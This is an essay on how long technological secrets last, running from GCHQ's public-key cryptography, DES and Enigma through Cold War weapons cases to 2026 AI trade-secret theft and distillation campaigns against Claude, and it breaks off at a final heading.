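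James Ellis, a GCHQ researcher, had assumed like everyone else that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone system in which the listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it at his own end. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, though the speakers have shared no secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. He proved within minutes that it could, at least in theory, and wrote up the proof in January 1970. He left the search for a practical method to others because his number theory was weak.

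Clifford Cocks found a workable method of public-key encryption in November 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ from a doctorate in number theory. He worked it out at home in an evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said it had helped that he didn't realise how many people had already failed.

His method uses the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. The recipient chooses primes P and Q and publishes only their product, N. The sender turns a message M into a coded message C:

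*C = the remainder from dividing M^N by N*

With the tiny primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Someone who knows the primes can calculate how to reverse this. Raising 18 to the power 5 and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Messages of 7 or more need a similar step with the other prime. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but with large enough primes an eavesdropper has no practical way to factor N.

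Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, devised a different method two months later. He followed it with a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key over an open line.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea in public in June 1976, without a working method. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history by Bomgardner, recounts that Ellis wrote a classified paper in July saying the two had little idea how to find one. A month later they had worked out the same simpler method as Williamson. In October an NSA official recorded that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the technique, was "a 'SECRET' no longer", and in November Diffie and Hellman published their method. Three researchers at MIT described essentially the same method as Cocks's in April 1977, and it became known as RSA, after their initials.

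GCHQ said nothing in public for another 20 years. It planned an announcement in 1987 but, by Singh's account, dropped it after a retired intelligence officer embarrassed the government with his memoir, *Spycatcher*. GCHQ made the announcement in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

### The attack that IBM did not mention

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. In 1977 the cipher IBM developed became an American government standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published every step of the cipher, but not the reasons for some of the design choices.

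The most puzzling parts were the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits (zeros and ones) with four. IBM had chosen their contents to resist an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines both messages with the same key bits, so at that step the key has no effect on the difference between them:

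*(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b*

XOR compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. Here a and b are the two inputs and k is the key.

The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key. The S-boxes make the difference harder to predict, but some outcomes remain more likely than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a certain difference produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. If the attacker finds a chain of likely differences running through the whole cipher, the final outputs reveal parts of the key.

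Coppersmith had helped to design DES. His team allowed no output difference to occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and took special care over the pattern that was most promising for an attacker. That pattern survives two rounds of the cipher with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. An attacker needs it to survive 12 of the 16 rounds, so it must succeed six times:

*(8,192 ÷ 35)⁶ ≈ 160 trillion*

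Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who made the attack public, estimated that it needs this many chosen messages. Few attackers could get a bank to encrypt so many.

IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After talks with the NSA, the team decided not to explain the S-boxes, because doing so would have revealed the attack. Coppersmith writes that the technique worked against many ciphers, and that disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

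The NSA seems to have known some of this before IBM did. Walter Tuchman, who spoke for IBM's designers, said that when the company sought permission to export DES, it learned that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". If so, IBM had rediscovered an NSA secret, and it stayed secret because the agency asked the company not to publish it.

### What outsiders could have worked out

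Tuchman made that remark at a government workshop in September 1976, attended by 42 people. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the discussion. A participant from Bell Labs said that the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random, and Tuchman agreed. David Kahn, a historian of codes, asked why IBM had not chosen them at random, and Tuchman replied that IBM's method made the cipher stronger.

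This was a large hint, because if random tables made the cipher weaker, some attack had to work better against them. Since the design principles were classified, the NSA probably knew of that attack. A researcher could have put random tables into DES and looked for the weakness. Biham and Shamir later found in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker.

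In 1976, Hellman and several colleagues worked out some of IBM's rules from the published tables, according to Coppersmith. But they didn't discover the attack those rules were meant to resist. Much of the discussion at the workshop was about the suspicion that the tables hid a trap door letting the NSA read messages.

There were also very few people who could act on the hint. Government officials knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA, about 35 of them at universities.

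Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis appeared in public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Biham and Shamir began work on the method the same year, and the first papers to describe it followed in 1990. Coppersmith then told them that IBM had known about it all along. He would not say whether it was the strongest attack his team had known about.

Don Coppersmith wrote his 1994 paper to show that DES had no trap door, and as one of its designers he had an interest in that conclusion. Biham and Shamir's results support him on the purpose of the S-boxes, though they can't rule out another kind of weakness. He also admitted that, as far as he remembered, IBM had not used the best rule for resisting linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui had just discovered.

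### Enigma: the enemy, the ally and the public

The German armed forces used the Enigma machine to encrypt much of their radio traffic. Bletchley Park began reading that traffic in 1940, and Germany kept using Enigma until it surrendered in 1945. Britain kept its codebreaking secret from Germany for about five years, which was as long as it needed to.

Britain did not keep its codebreaking secret from its Soviet ally. John Cairncross, the probable source of the British atomic report that reached Moscow in 1941, went to work at Bletchley Park in 1942 and began passing decrypted German messages to his Soviet controller. The secret therefore took about two years to leak. KGB archives record 5,832 documents from him between 1941 and 1945, according to Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*, though some of these came from his other jobs. Moscow distrusted most of what he sent.

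Churchill had been giving Stalin some of Bletchley's information since 1941, so part of what Cairncross supplied was already reaching Moscow officially. But Cairncross supplied the decrypts themselves, which also showed how well Britain could read German ciphers.

Historians often connect Cairncross's material with the Battle of Kursk in 1943. *The Mitrokhin Archive*, a book based on notes from KGB files, credits the decrypts with helping Soviet aircraft destroy more than 500 German planes on the ground. Files that MI5, Britain's security service, released in January 2025 give some reason for caution about the link to Kursk. Sigint Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025), a blog post on those files, reports that Cairncross first named a different battle, Kharkov, as the one his material had helped to win.

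The leak mattered in a new way once the Soviet Union went from ally to rival. In the spring of 1949 Cairncross invited Henry Dryden, a wartime acquaintance who still worked at GCHQ, to lunch and asked whether the agency was doing as well against Soviet codes as it had against German ones. Dryden mumbled something discouraging, although the Venona codebreakers were by then reading some of Moscow's wartime cables.

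The British public did not learn for 34 years that Britain had broken Enigma. For most of that time, the secrecy can't have kept the story from Moscow, but it could still have helped Britain against other countries whose officials trusted similar machines.

### How long each secret lasted

| Secret | Start | Until outsiders found it | Until a spy passed it on | Until the public learned who had it first |
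|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | 6.4 years | No known case | 28 years |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | 3.4 years | No known case | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | About 16 years | No known case | About 18 years |
| Breaking of Enigma | 1940 | Not found by Germany in 5 years of war | About 2 years | 34 years |

The rediscovery dates are based on published research. A foreign agency could have made the same discoveries earlier and kept them secret, as IBM and the NSA did, so a rival state may have been behind for less time than the table suggests. The figure for differential cryptanalysis could be too low, because the NSA has not said when it first knew of the technique. The fourth column would look the same if a spy had gone undetected.

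### Why these secrets lasted

At GCHQ and IBM, only small groups needed to know the secrets. Coppersmith names ten people on the DES team, including himself, and mentions several consultants. But Bletchley Park employed thousands, so small groups can't fully explain why secrecy held. Sigint Historian thinks that other Soviet sympathisers probably worked there too, but that few could have passed on anything useful. Someone who handled one stage of the codebreaking saw only fragments. Cairncross, however, worked in Hut 3, which turned decrypts into finished intelligence reports, so he could pass on documents that made sense by themselves.

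None of the three secrets required a test explosion or an aircraft that people could photograph. DES was public, but outsiders could tell from it only that someone had chosen the tables carefully.

Rediscovery was also much more damaging because cryptography needed no factory. The Soviet Union took almost four years to turn the plutonium bomb design into a bomb, whereas a mathematician who finds a cryptographic method has nearly everything needed to use it. And because the rediscoverers published, every government could read their work at once.

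Law and habit kept the staff quiet. By 1982 Diffie had heard enough to seek out Ellis, and bought him cider in a Cheltenham pub. When Diffie asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. But Ellis may have been less discreet at another point that evening, as The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that he also told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did".

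Differential cryptanalysis, though, may have stayed secret for so long mainly because hardly anyone outside government was looking for it. GCHQ's discoveries, which solved a problem that banks and computer networks were also starting to face, stayed secret for a much shorter time.

### What secrecy cost

GCHQ considered using Cocks's method and decided it was too expensive. Computers of the 1970s would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. Cocks thinks the decision was right at the time.

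Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British also failed to see that their invention could be used for key management and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He seems to be wrong about key management, since Ellis began with that problem. His criticism about signatures is stronger. GCHQ had few customers who would have wanted signatures, and secrecy kept it from finding out what businesses needed.

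In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, Hannigan (2016) attributed the later success of public-key cryptography to academic research and the companies that built the internet. He admitted that his agency had not been "instinctively keen to share". Earlier publication might not have brought online shopping any sooner, because the internet and cheap computing had to come first. But for about six years, nobody outside the intelligence agencies could build on Ellis's idea.

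Coppersmith says the designers of DES withheld their reasons because of the cipher's hidden strengths, but their silence encouraged people to suspect hidden weaknesses. Because of the secrecy, other designers also made mistakes that IBM knew how to avoid. FEAL's designers presented it as better than DES in several respects, but den Boer broke its first version with no more than 10,000 chosen messages. Weak foreign ciphers like FEAL were presumably part of the advantage the NSA wanted to protect.

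## What the seven historical cases have in common and where they differ

The Soviet Union learned that an atomic bomb was feasible about three months after British physicists reported it, while IBM's secret method for attacking ciphers stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. The table compares these two cases with the other five. Estimates marked "weak" are based on little direct evidence or depend heavily on which comparison is used.

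| Case | Kind of secret | Time to leak | Lead | Time saved | What limited the rival most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Feasibility, design and production methods | About 3 months for the British report | 4.1 years | 1–2 years, perhaps 3 | Uranium and plutonium |
| Hydrogen bomb | One compact idea | No known leak; rediscovered in about 3 years | 3.1 years | Little or none | Finding the idea |
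| Western aircraft and missiles | Design of a finished machine | About 2–3 years | 4–5 years | 2–5 years for the B-29 (weak) | Materials and factories |
| Computer chips | Mainly production skill | Samples were on sale | 4–6 years for microprocessors | Unknown | Manufacturing |
| Quiet submarines | Many small improvements | No single date | 9–18 years | Several years, if Walker prompted the Soviet effort (weak) | A late start and uneven manufacturing |
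| Stealth aircraft | Shapes, materials and production skill | 1 year for the programme's existence, 21 for hardware | 12–34 years (weak) | No convincing estimate | A late start and engines |
| Secret cryptography | Compact ideas, and the fact that Britain could read Enigma | About 2 years for Enigma; no known leak of the others | 3–16 years (weak) | None known | Few people were looking |

The rival is the Soviet Union in the first five rows and China in the sixth. For cryptography, the lead is the time until outside researchers published the same discovery. Seven cases, five of which involve the same rival, can't prove a general rule, but they can show where a plausible rule fails.

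### Four explanations

Compact ideas should reach rivals sooner than production skill, because one person can pass them on or come up with them independently. Most cases in the table fit this pattern. The two-stage principle of the hydrogen bomb and GCHQ's first workable method of public-key cryptography each lasted a little over three years, while the leads in quiet submarines and stealth lasted at least nine.

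Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a credible one from unclassified information. They succeeded, though only on paper, and by then everyone knew that a bomb was possible.

IBM's attack on ciphers fits this explanation worst, since it was as simple as GCHQ's discoveries but stayed secret much longer. The number of capable people looking for an idea seems to matter at least as much as the idea's simplicity.

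Another explanation is that a rival's industry matters more than its spies. This fits the Soviet atomic bomb, Soviet chips and East German electronics, where engineers already had foreign designs but limited manufacturing slowed them down. It fits secret cryptography worst, because nobody needs a factory to use a mathematical method or read a stolen decrypt. It also fits the hydrogen bomb poorly, because by 1954 the Soviet Union had most of the industry it needed but still lacked the necessary idea.

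Stolen information should also go out of date faster when the technology improves quickly. Chips fit this well, and so does stealth, where Noshir Gowadia's old knowledge still found a buyer. The Nene jet engine fits worst. Jet engines were improving rapidly in the 1940s, yet the Soviet Union got great value from the Nene because its engineers copied it quickly enough to use it before it went out of date.

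Finally, the size of the group explains only some of the cases, because a larger group includes more people who might talk, but one person with the right access is enough to leak a secret. The small teams at GCHQ and IBM kept their secrets well, but so did the much larger workforce behind stealth. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes how Northrop hired many thousands of people to build the B-2 bomber, most of them at a former car factory outside Los Angeles. The aircraft's shape, which could have given Soviet engineers clues about how to detect it, still stayed secret for most of the 1980s. The British committee that judged the atomic bomb feasible was tiny by comparison, yet its report probably reached Moscow through a minister's private secretary.

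### When the rival started trying

The longest leads in the table include years when the rival was hardly competing. China began work on a stealth fighter only in the late 1990s. The Soviet Navy accepted very noisy submarines for more than a decade. France had atomic bombs for years before its government took much interest in a hydrogen bomb. A lead of 30 years may therefore be a poor measure of how long a determined rival would have needed.

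Brow compares political context, industrial capacity, security, and how well a state fits a new technology into its forces. Radar shows why he included the last factor. A German inventor demonstrated a practical radar in 1904, and Germany looked stronger than Britain in science and industry, but Britain had the advantage in the Battle of Britain in 1940.

### Why stolen information is hard to use

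Britain and the Soviet Union both began their bomb programmes by trying to copy the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team had only documents to work from, while the British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, who was supplying information to both programmes. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* compares the two programmes in a chapter written with Graham Spinardi. The Soviet copy took four years from the arrival of Fuchs's papers and the British copy took five, both longer than the original bomb had taken.

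The Soviet Union and Britain both underestimated the work. When the Soviet designer Yuli Khariton asked for 70 people for his laboratory, officials wondered why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. In 1944 British planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the British programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the bomb's components, but they had not worked on every part of it and often did not know how to make them.

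MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. One said that a new designer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried to write a classified textbook containing the necessary knowledge but couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

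Some of these witnesses were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much their craft depended on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. They also report that, as of the mid-1990s, the first test by every country after the United States seemed to have worked. This counts against their own argument, because such a record would be surprising if designers could learn only by practice.

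The British case also suggests that missing know-how was not the main obstacle. Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had Los Alamos veterans and the Soviets had only their papers. The delay was partly because other parts of the British government would not release skilled staff and partly because less money went into making plutonium. A lack of tacit knowledge probably slowed both programmes, but government priority and industrial capacity seem to have mattered more.

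Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, applied a similar argument to hacking. In the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015), he wrote that China struggled to gain an advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally, let alone from the petabytes its hackers had stolen. There was too much to sort through, and Chinese agencies did not share information well. He thought absorption was hardest for the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft. In *From Exploitation to Innovation*, Lindsay and Cheung (2015) distinguish acquiring foreign technology, which is all that hackers can do, from absorbing and applying it.

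Lindsay's low estimate of the threat was controversial, and he defended it against the lawyer Joel Brenner in *Correspondence* (Brenner and Lindsay 2015). James Lewis, a technology specialist at a Washington think tank, had a different emphasis in earlier testimony published by USCC. He thought China would probably have needed "years longer" to produce a stealth fighter without espionage, though he did not say how many.

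Lewis also responded to the argument from tacit knowledge. Arms companies keep digital records of past programmes, which show how designs changed, what happened in tests and how engineers solved production problems. Hackers who copy these records get some of the experience that a drawing leaves out. According to Lewis, the records became more useful as China trained people who could understand them, partly through foreign companies that built aircraft there.

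China later built many stealth fighters, which supports Lewis on airframes, but doubts about the fighters' engines continue, as Lindsay's account would suggest. Lindsay was describing China as it was in 2015, and a state that invests for decades can become much better at using what it steals.

### Bostrom's technology races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to learn how far one AI project might get ahead of the next. He measured the gap between the first country to achieve each of six technologies and its nearest rival.

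| Technology | Gap |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

The median gap in Bostrom's list of races is 20 months. The median lead in the table of seven cases is four to six years, depending on which end of each range one uses. Bostrom's figures for the two bombs match the ones given here, so the difference comes from his choice of races.

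All six technologies in Bostrom's table are nuclear weapons or rockets, and the United States and the Soviet Union badly wanted every one of them. Both countries were already working on large rockets, so it isn't surprising that they launched satellites within months of each other. The table leaves out technologies that a rival took up late, such as stealth, or could not manufacture well, such as chips. It also leaves out secrets that lasted, though Bostrom discusses some of these separately, including GCHQ's cryptography and China's monopoly on silk, which he says lasted more than two thousand years.

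Measuring each lead against the nearest rival also makes the gaps shorter. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but 19 years before China. The choice of these seven cases probably makes the gaps longer, because a lead of one month gives a rival little reason to spy and so is less likely to be studied as a case of secrecy.

KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, asked how useful bombs and space projects are for picturing what will happen with AI. The guide also included a different view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing them than by using them alone. Several of the historical leads shrank this way. Britain sold its jet engines, and American companies sold their chips openly. But the US Air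 Force had no such reason to sell the B-2.

### What secrecy cost its keepers

Compartmentalisation protects secrets but slows down the people working on them, as it did Soviet chip designers and Igor Kurchatov's colleagues. Los Alamos let its scientists talk freely and had a bomb ready little more than two years after it opened, but the same freedom helped Klaus Fuchs spy for the Soviet Union. Nobody has worked out how much longer the project would have taken under stricter rules, so it is hard to say whether Oppenheimer was right to allow open discussion.

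Secrecy also weakened democratic control of the B-2. According to Collier, at one stage only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, refused to publish the bomber's cost. Senator John Glenn warned him that this was "eroding congressional support for the program".

In 1986 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked Weinberger for the most basic figures, and he released some of them. Congress then put disclosure rules into the defence act for 1988 and 1989. By 1989 the committee's chairman estimated that each aircraft would cost more than $1 billion. The government eventually cut the order to 20, at a total cost of $44.7 billion, or about $2.2 billion each.

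The smaller order also raised that price, because it spread the cost of development over fewer aircraft. But most of Congress had little chance to question the programme while it was still cheap to change. Collier argues that the reporting rules, which are still law, show that oversight and secrecy can coexist. That seems right for budgets, at least, since Soviet engineers would have learned very little from a bomber's price about how to find it on radar.

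The case of Qian Xuesen shows how security measures can give knowledge to a rival. Qian was a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had worked on American military research. The United States deported him in 1955 on unproven suspicions of disloyalty, and he went on to lead the development of China's missiles. He brought China engineering experience and the ability to train others, which a spy could not have provided by passing on documents.

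Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", even if they do little to stop a technology from spreading. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing the central idea behind the hydrogen bomb, more than a decade after the fifth country had tested a bomb based on it. GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for 20 years after outsiders had published the same methods. By then, the main effect of secrecy was that the public didn't know the history and the inventors didn't get credit.

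### When the costs are worth paying

The case for accepting these drawbacks is that even a short delay can be valuable. Britain needed to hide its codebreaking from Germany only until the war ended, and it did. Better security in the Manhattan Project might have left Stalin without a bomb when he approved the invasion of South Korea. Dennis argues similarly that the time a new nuclear weapons programme spends acquiring tacit knowledge gives other governments time to think and act.

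Wellerstein suggests that secrecy may be justified when others are unlikely to discover the information independently, when its harmful uses could greatly outweigh its good ones, and when the controls would work. Public-key cryptography failed the first two tests, since outsiders discovered it within a few years and it became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. The production methods for the atomic bomb come closer to passing, because other countries could work them out only slowly and at great expense, and a government could guard the plants and much of the uranium as well as the papers.

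## What has leaked from AI companies so far

Outsiders have obtained data-centre documents and staff discussions from American AI companies, along with millions of answers from their models. No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own services.

### The engineer who copied Google's data-centre documents

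Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's technology to build them an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

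The documents described the hardware and software for training AI models, not the models themselves. They covered Google's own AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. To use the documents, a rival would still have needed someone to make the chips.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*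 (2026), the judge found no sign of government ties among the people Ding worked with in China.

The trade secret convictions stood, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Noshir Gowadia got 32 years for selling China his knowledge of stealth, but he had also designed part of a missile for a foreign government. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in Ding's business network (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was then appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

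It is unclear whether the theft helped anyone. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," Ding's lawyer told the jury, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, no rival ever had the secrets, and the theft saved no one any time. The case is better evidence about Google's security. Ding copied documents for about 11 months while arranging a second career in China, and he still worked at Google eight months after he stopped copying.

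### The hacker who read OpenAI's internal discussions

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by Malaysia's The Star, cites two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

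Such discussions can still be valuable, because researchers talking among themselves may mention which ideas failed and which tricks made a difference, details that finished documents tend to leave out. Nobody has said publicly how much the hacker took or what happened to the material. Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government.

OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only from the newspaper report in July 2024. If those two people had not talked to a reporter, the best-known intrusion at an AI company might still be secret. Other companies may well have had breaches they never disclosed.

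### Whether a state has stolen model weights

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. John Walker sold American naval codes for about 17 years before the FBI arrested him, which is much longer than ChatGPT has been available (since late 2022). A state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and so might the company that lost them.

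Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, go much further and claim that foreign spies have penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Their 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, relies largely on interviews with unnamed people, including intelligence professionals and staff at AI companies. Some of these people were well placed to know, but outsiders can't check what they said. "Penetrated" could mean anything from one informant in a sales office to a copy of the weights in Beijing. An informant is easy to believe, given that the Manhattan Project had about ten known spies despite far stricter security, but a claim that the weights were stolen would need much better evidence.

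Several Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to collect answers from the American model Claude, as the next part describes. They probably did not have the weights of the models they were questioning, because a company with the weights and enough chips could run the model itself and collect as many answers as it liked. This indirect evidence is weaker for the Chinese state, whose intelligence services might steal a model and share it with nobody.

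### Millions of questions for Claude

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that the three had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to Just Security.

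Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of what it called the largest known attack of this kind. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures from that accusation, but they were soon out of date. According to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

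| Period | Whom Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| May to July 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The last two periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. Dividing each total by the number of days gives an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first Alibaba period and 1.6 million in the second, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Better detection could explain part of that increase. The exchanges also became more elaborate. Anthropic said some of the later ones involved teams of AI agents carrying out tasks, so whoever collected them could have recorded how Claude worked through a job as well as its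 final answer.

Only Anthropic can see the full records behind these numbers, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from learning from its product. But American security agencies have since made broader accusations.

### The American government's advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says that it led to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but does not say how many months they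 saved.

The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission sent spies to get the technology on its lists, whereas the advisory mostly describes companies trying to improve their own products.

Some of the advisory's details are odd. It lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several campaigns into one list. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The lists are therefore a poor guide to which stolen answers went into which model,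 though neither problem refutes the main accusation.

The agencies recommend, among other things, that American companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect a customer of distilling the models, so that the copied material is worth less. Gus Weiss proposed a similar tactic in the 1980s, feeding faulty technology to Soviet collectors. An AI company has to be more careful, because a wrong guess would give a paying customer worse answers.

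### What the accused companies say

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Moonshot has since defended its Kimi K3 model, which the American agencies say it trained partly on data from Claude Fable 5. According to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), Moonshot says K3 improved mainly because of the company's own new architecture and was not a distilled copy of an existing model.

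She Zongming lists four of Moonshot's innovations, including a different way for the model to keep track of long texts and a new method of adjusting its weights during training. He is right that none of them could have come from distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how its designers arranged its internal parts. But Moonshot could have designed an original architecture and still trained the model partly on Claude's answers, just as Tupolev's engineers put a Soviet engine in a copied American bomber.

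After American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models for about three months from late July 2026. Critics took this as a sign that the Chinese companies could not make progress without distillation. On 24 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement on K3. She Zongming also argues that this release disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

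It probably shows that "entirely" was wrong. It shows less about whether distillation helped, because Moonshot could have used answers it collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the new defences worked. The three months without a major model are equally ambiguous, since AI companies often go that long between them.

### How much distillation contributes

The dates suggest that distillation matters most late in a model's development. Companies first train a model on large amounts of text, then refine it with worked examples and practice tasks that reward good results. Much of the material that the advisory says Moonshot took was for this second stage. Claude Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by the end of July. Moonshot therefore had less than eight weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them,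 which is enough time to refine a model but hardly enough to create one from scratch.

Refinement can still account for much of a model's usefulness. In October, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, meaning the best one whose weights anyone could download. It scored just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the advisory says that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by the middle of the year. A model trained on another model's outputs would be expected to score slightly below it, but so would a model from a company a few months behind in its own research, so the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

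The size of the campaigns is better evidence that distillation is valuable, because a company would be unlikely to arrange millions of exchanges a day if they did little for its models. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Likewise, according to the advisory, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as its training cost leaves out the cost of getting the distilled data.

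But a short delay doesn't require distillation on this scale. In July 2024, before the period the advisory covers, the American company Meta published the weights of a model only 71 days behind the best closed ones. Meta had far more chips than most Chinese companies, so the comparison is imperfect. Publishing weights also helps everyone who is behind. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI all publish theirs, and each can study the others' models without breaking anyone's terms of use.

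Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time distillation saved. Soviet ministries at least reported what they thought each stolen item had saved them, even if they exaggerated. A Chinese AI company could make a better estimate by training the same model with and without the copied answers, but it would have little reason to publish the results. On the available evidence, distillation looks like an important supplement to the companies' own research, and calling it "core" seems too strong.

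### The lead in December 2026

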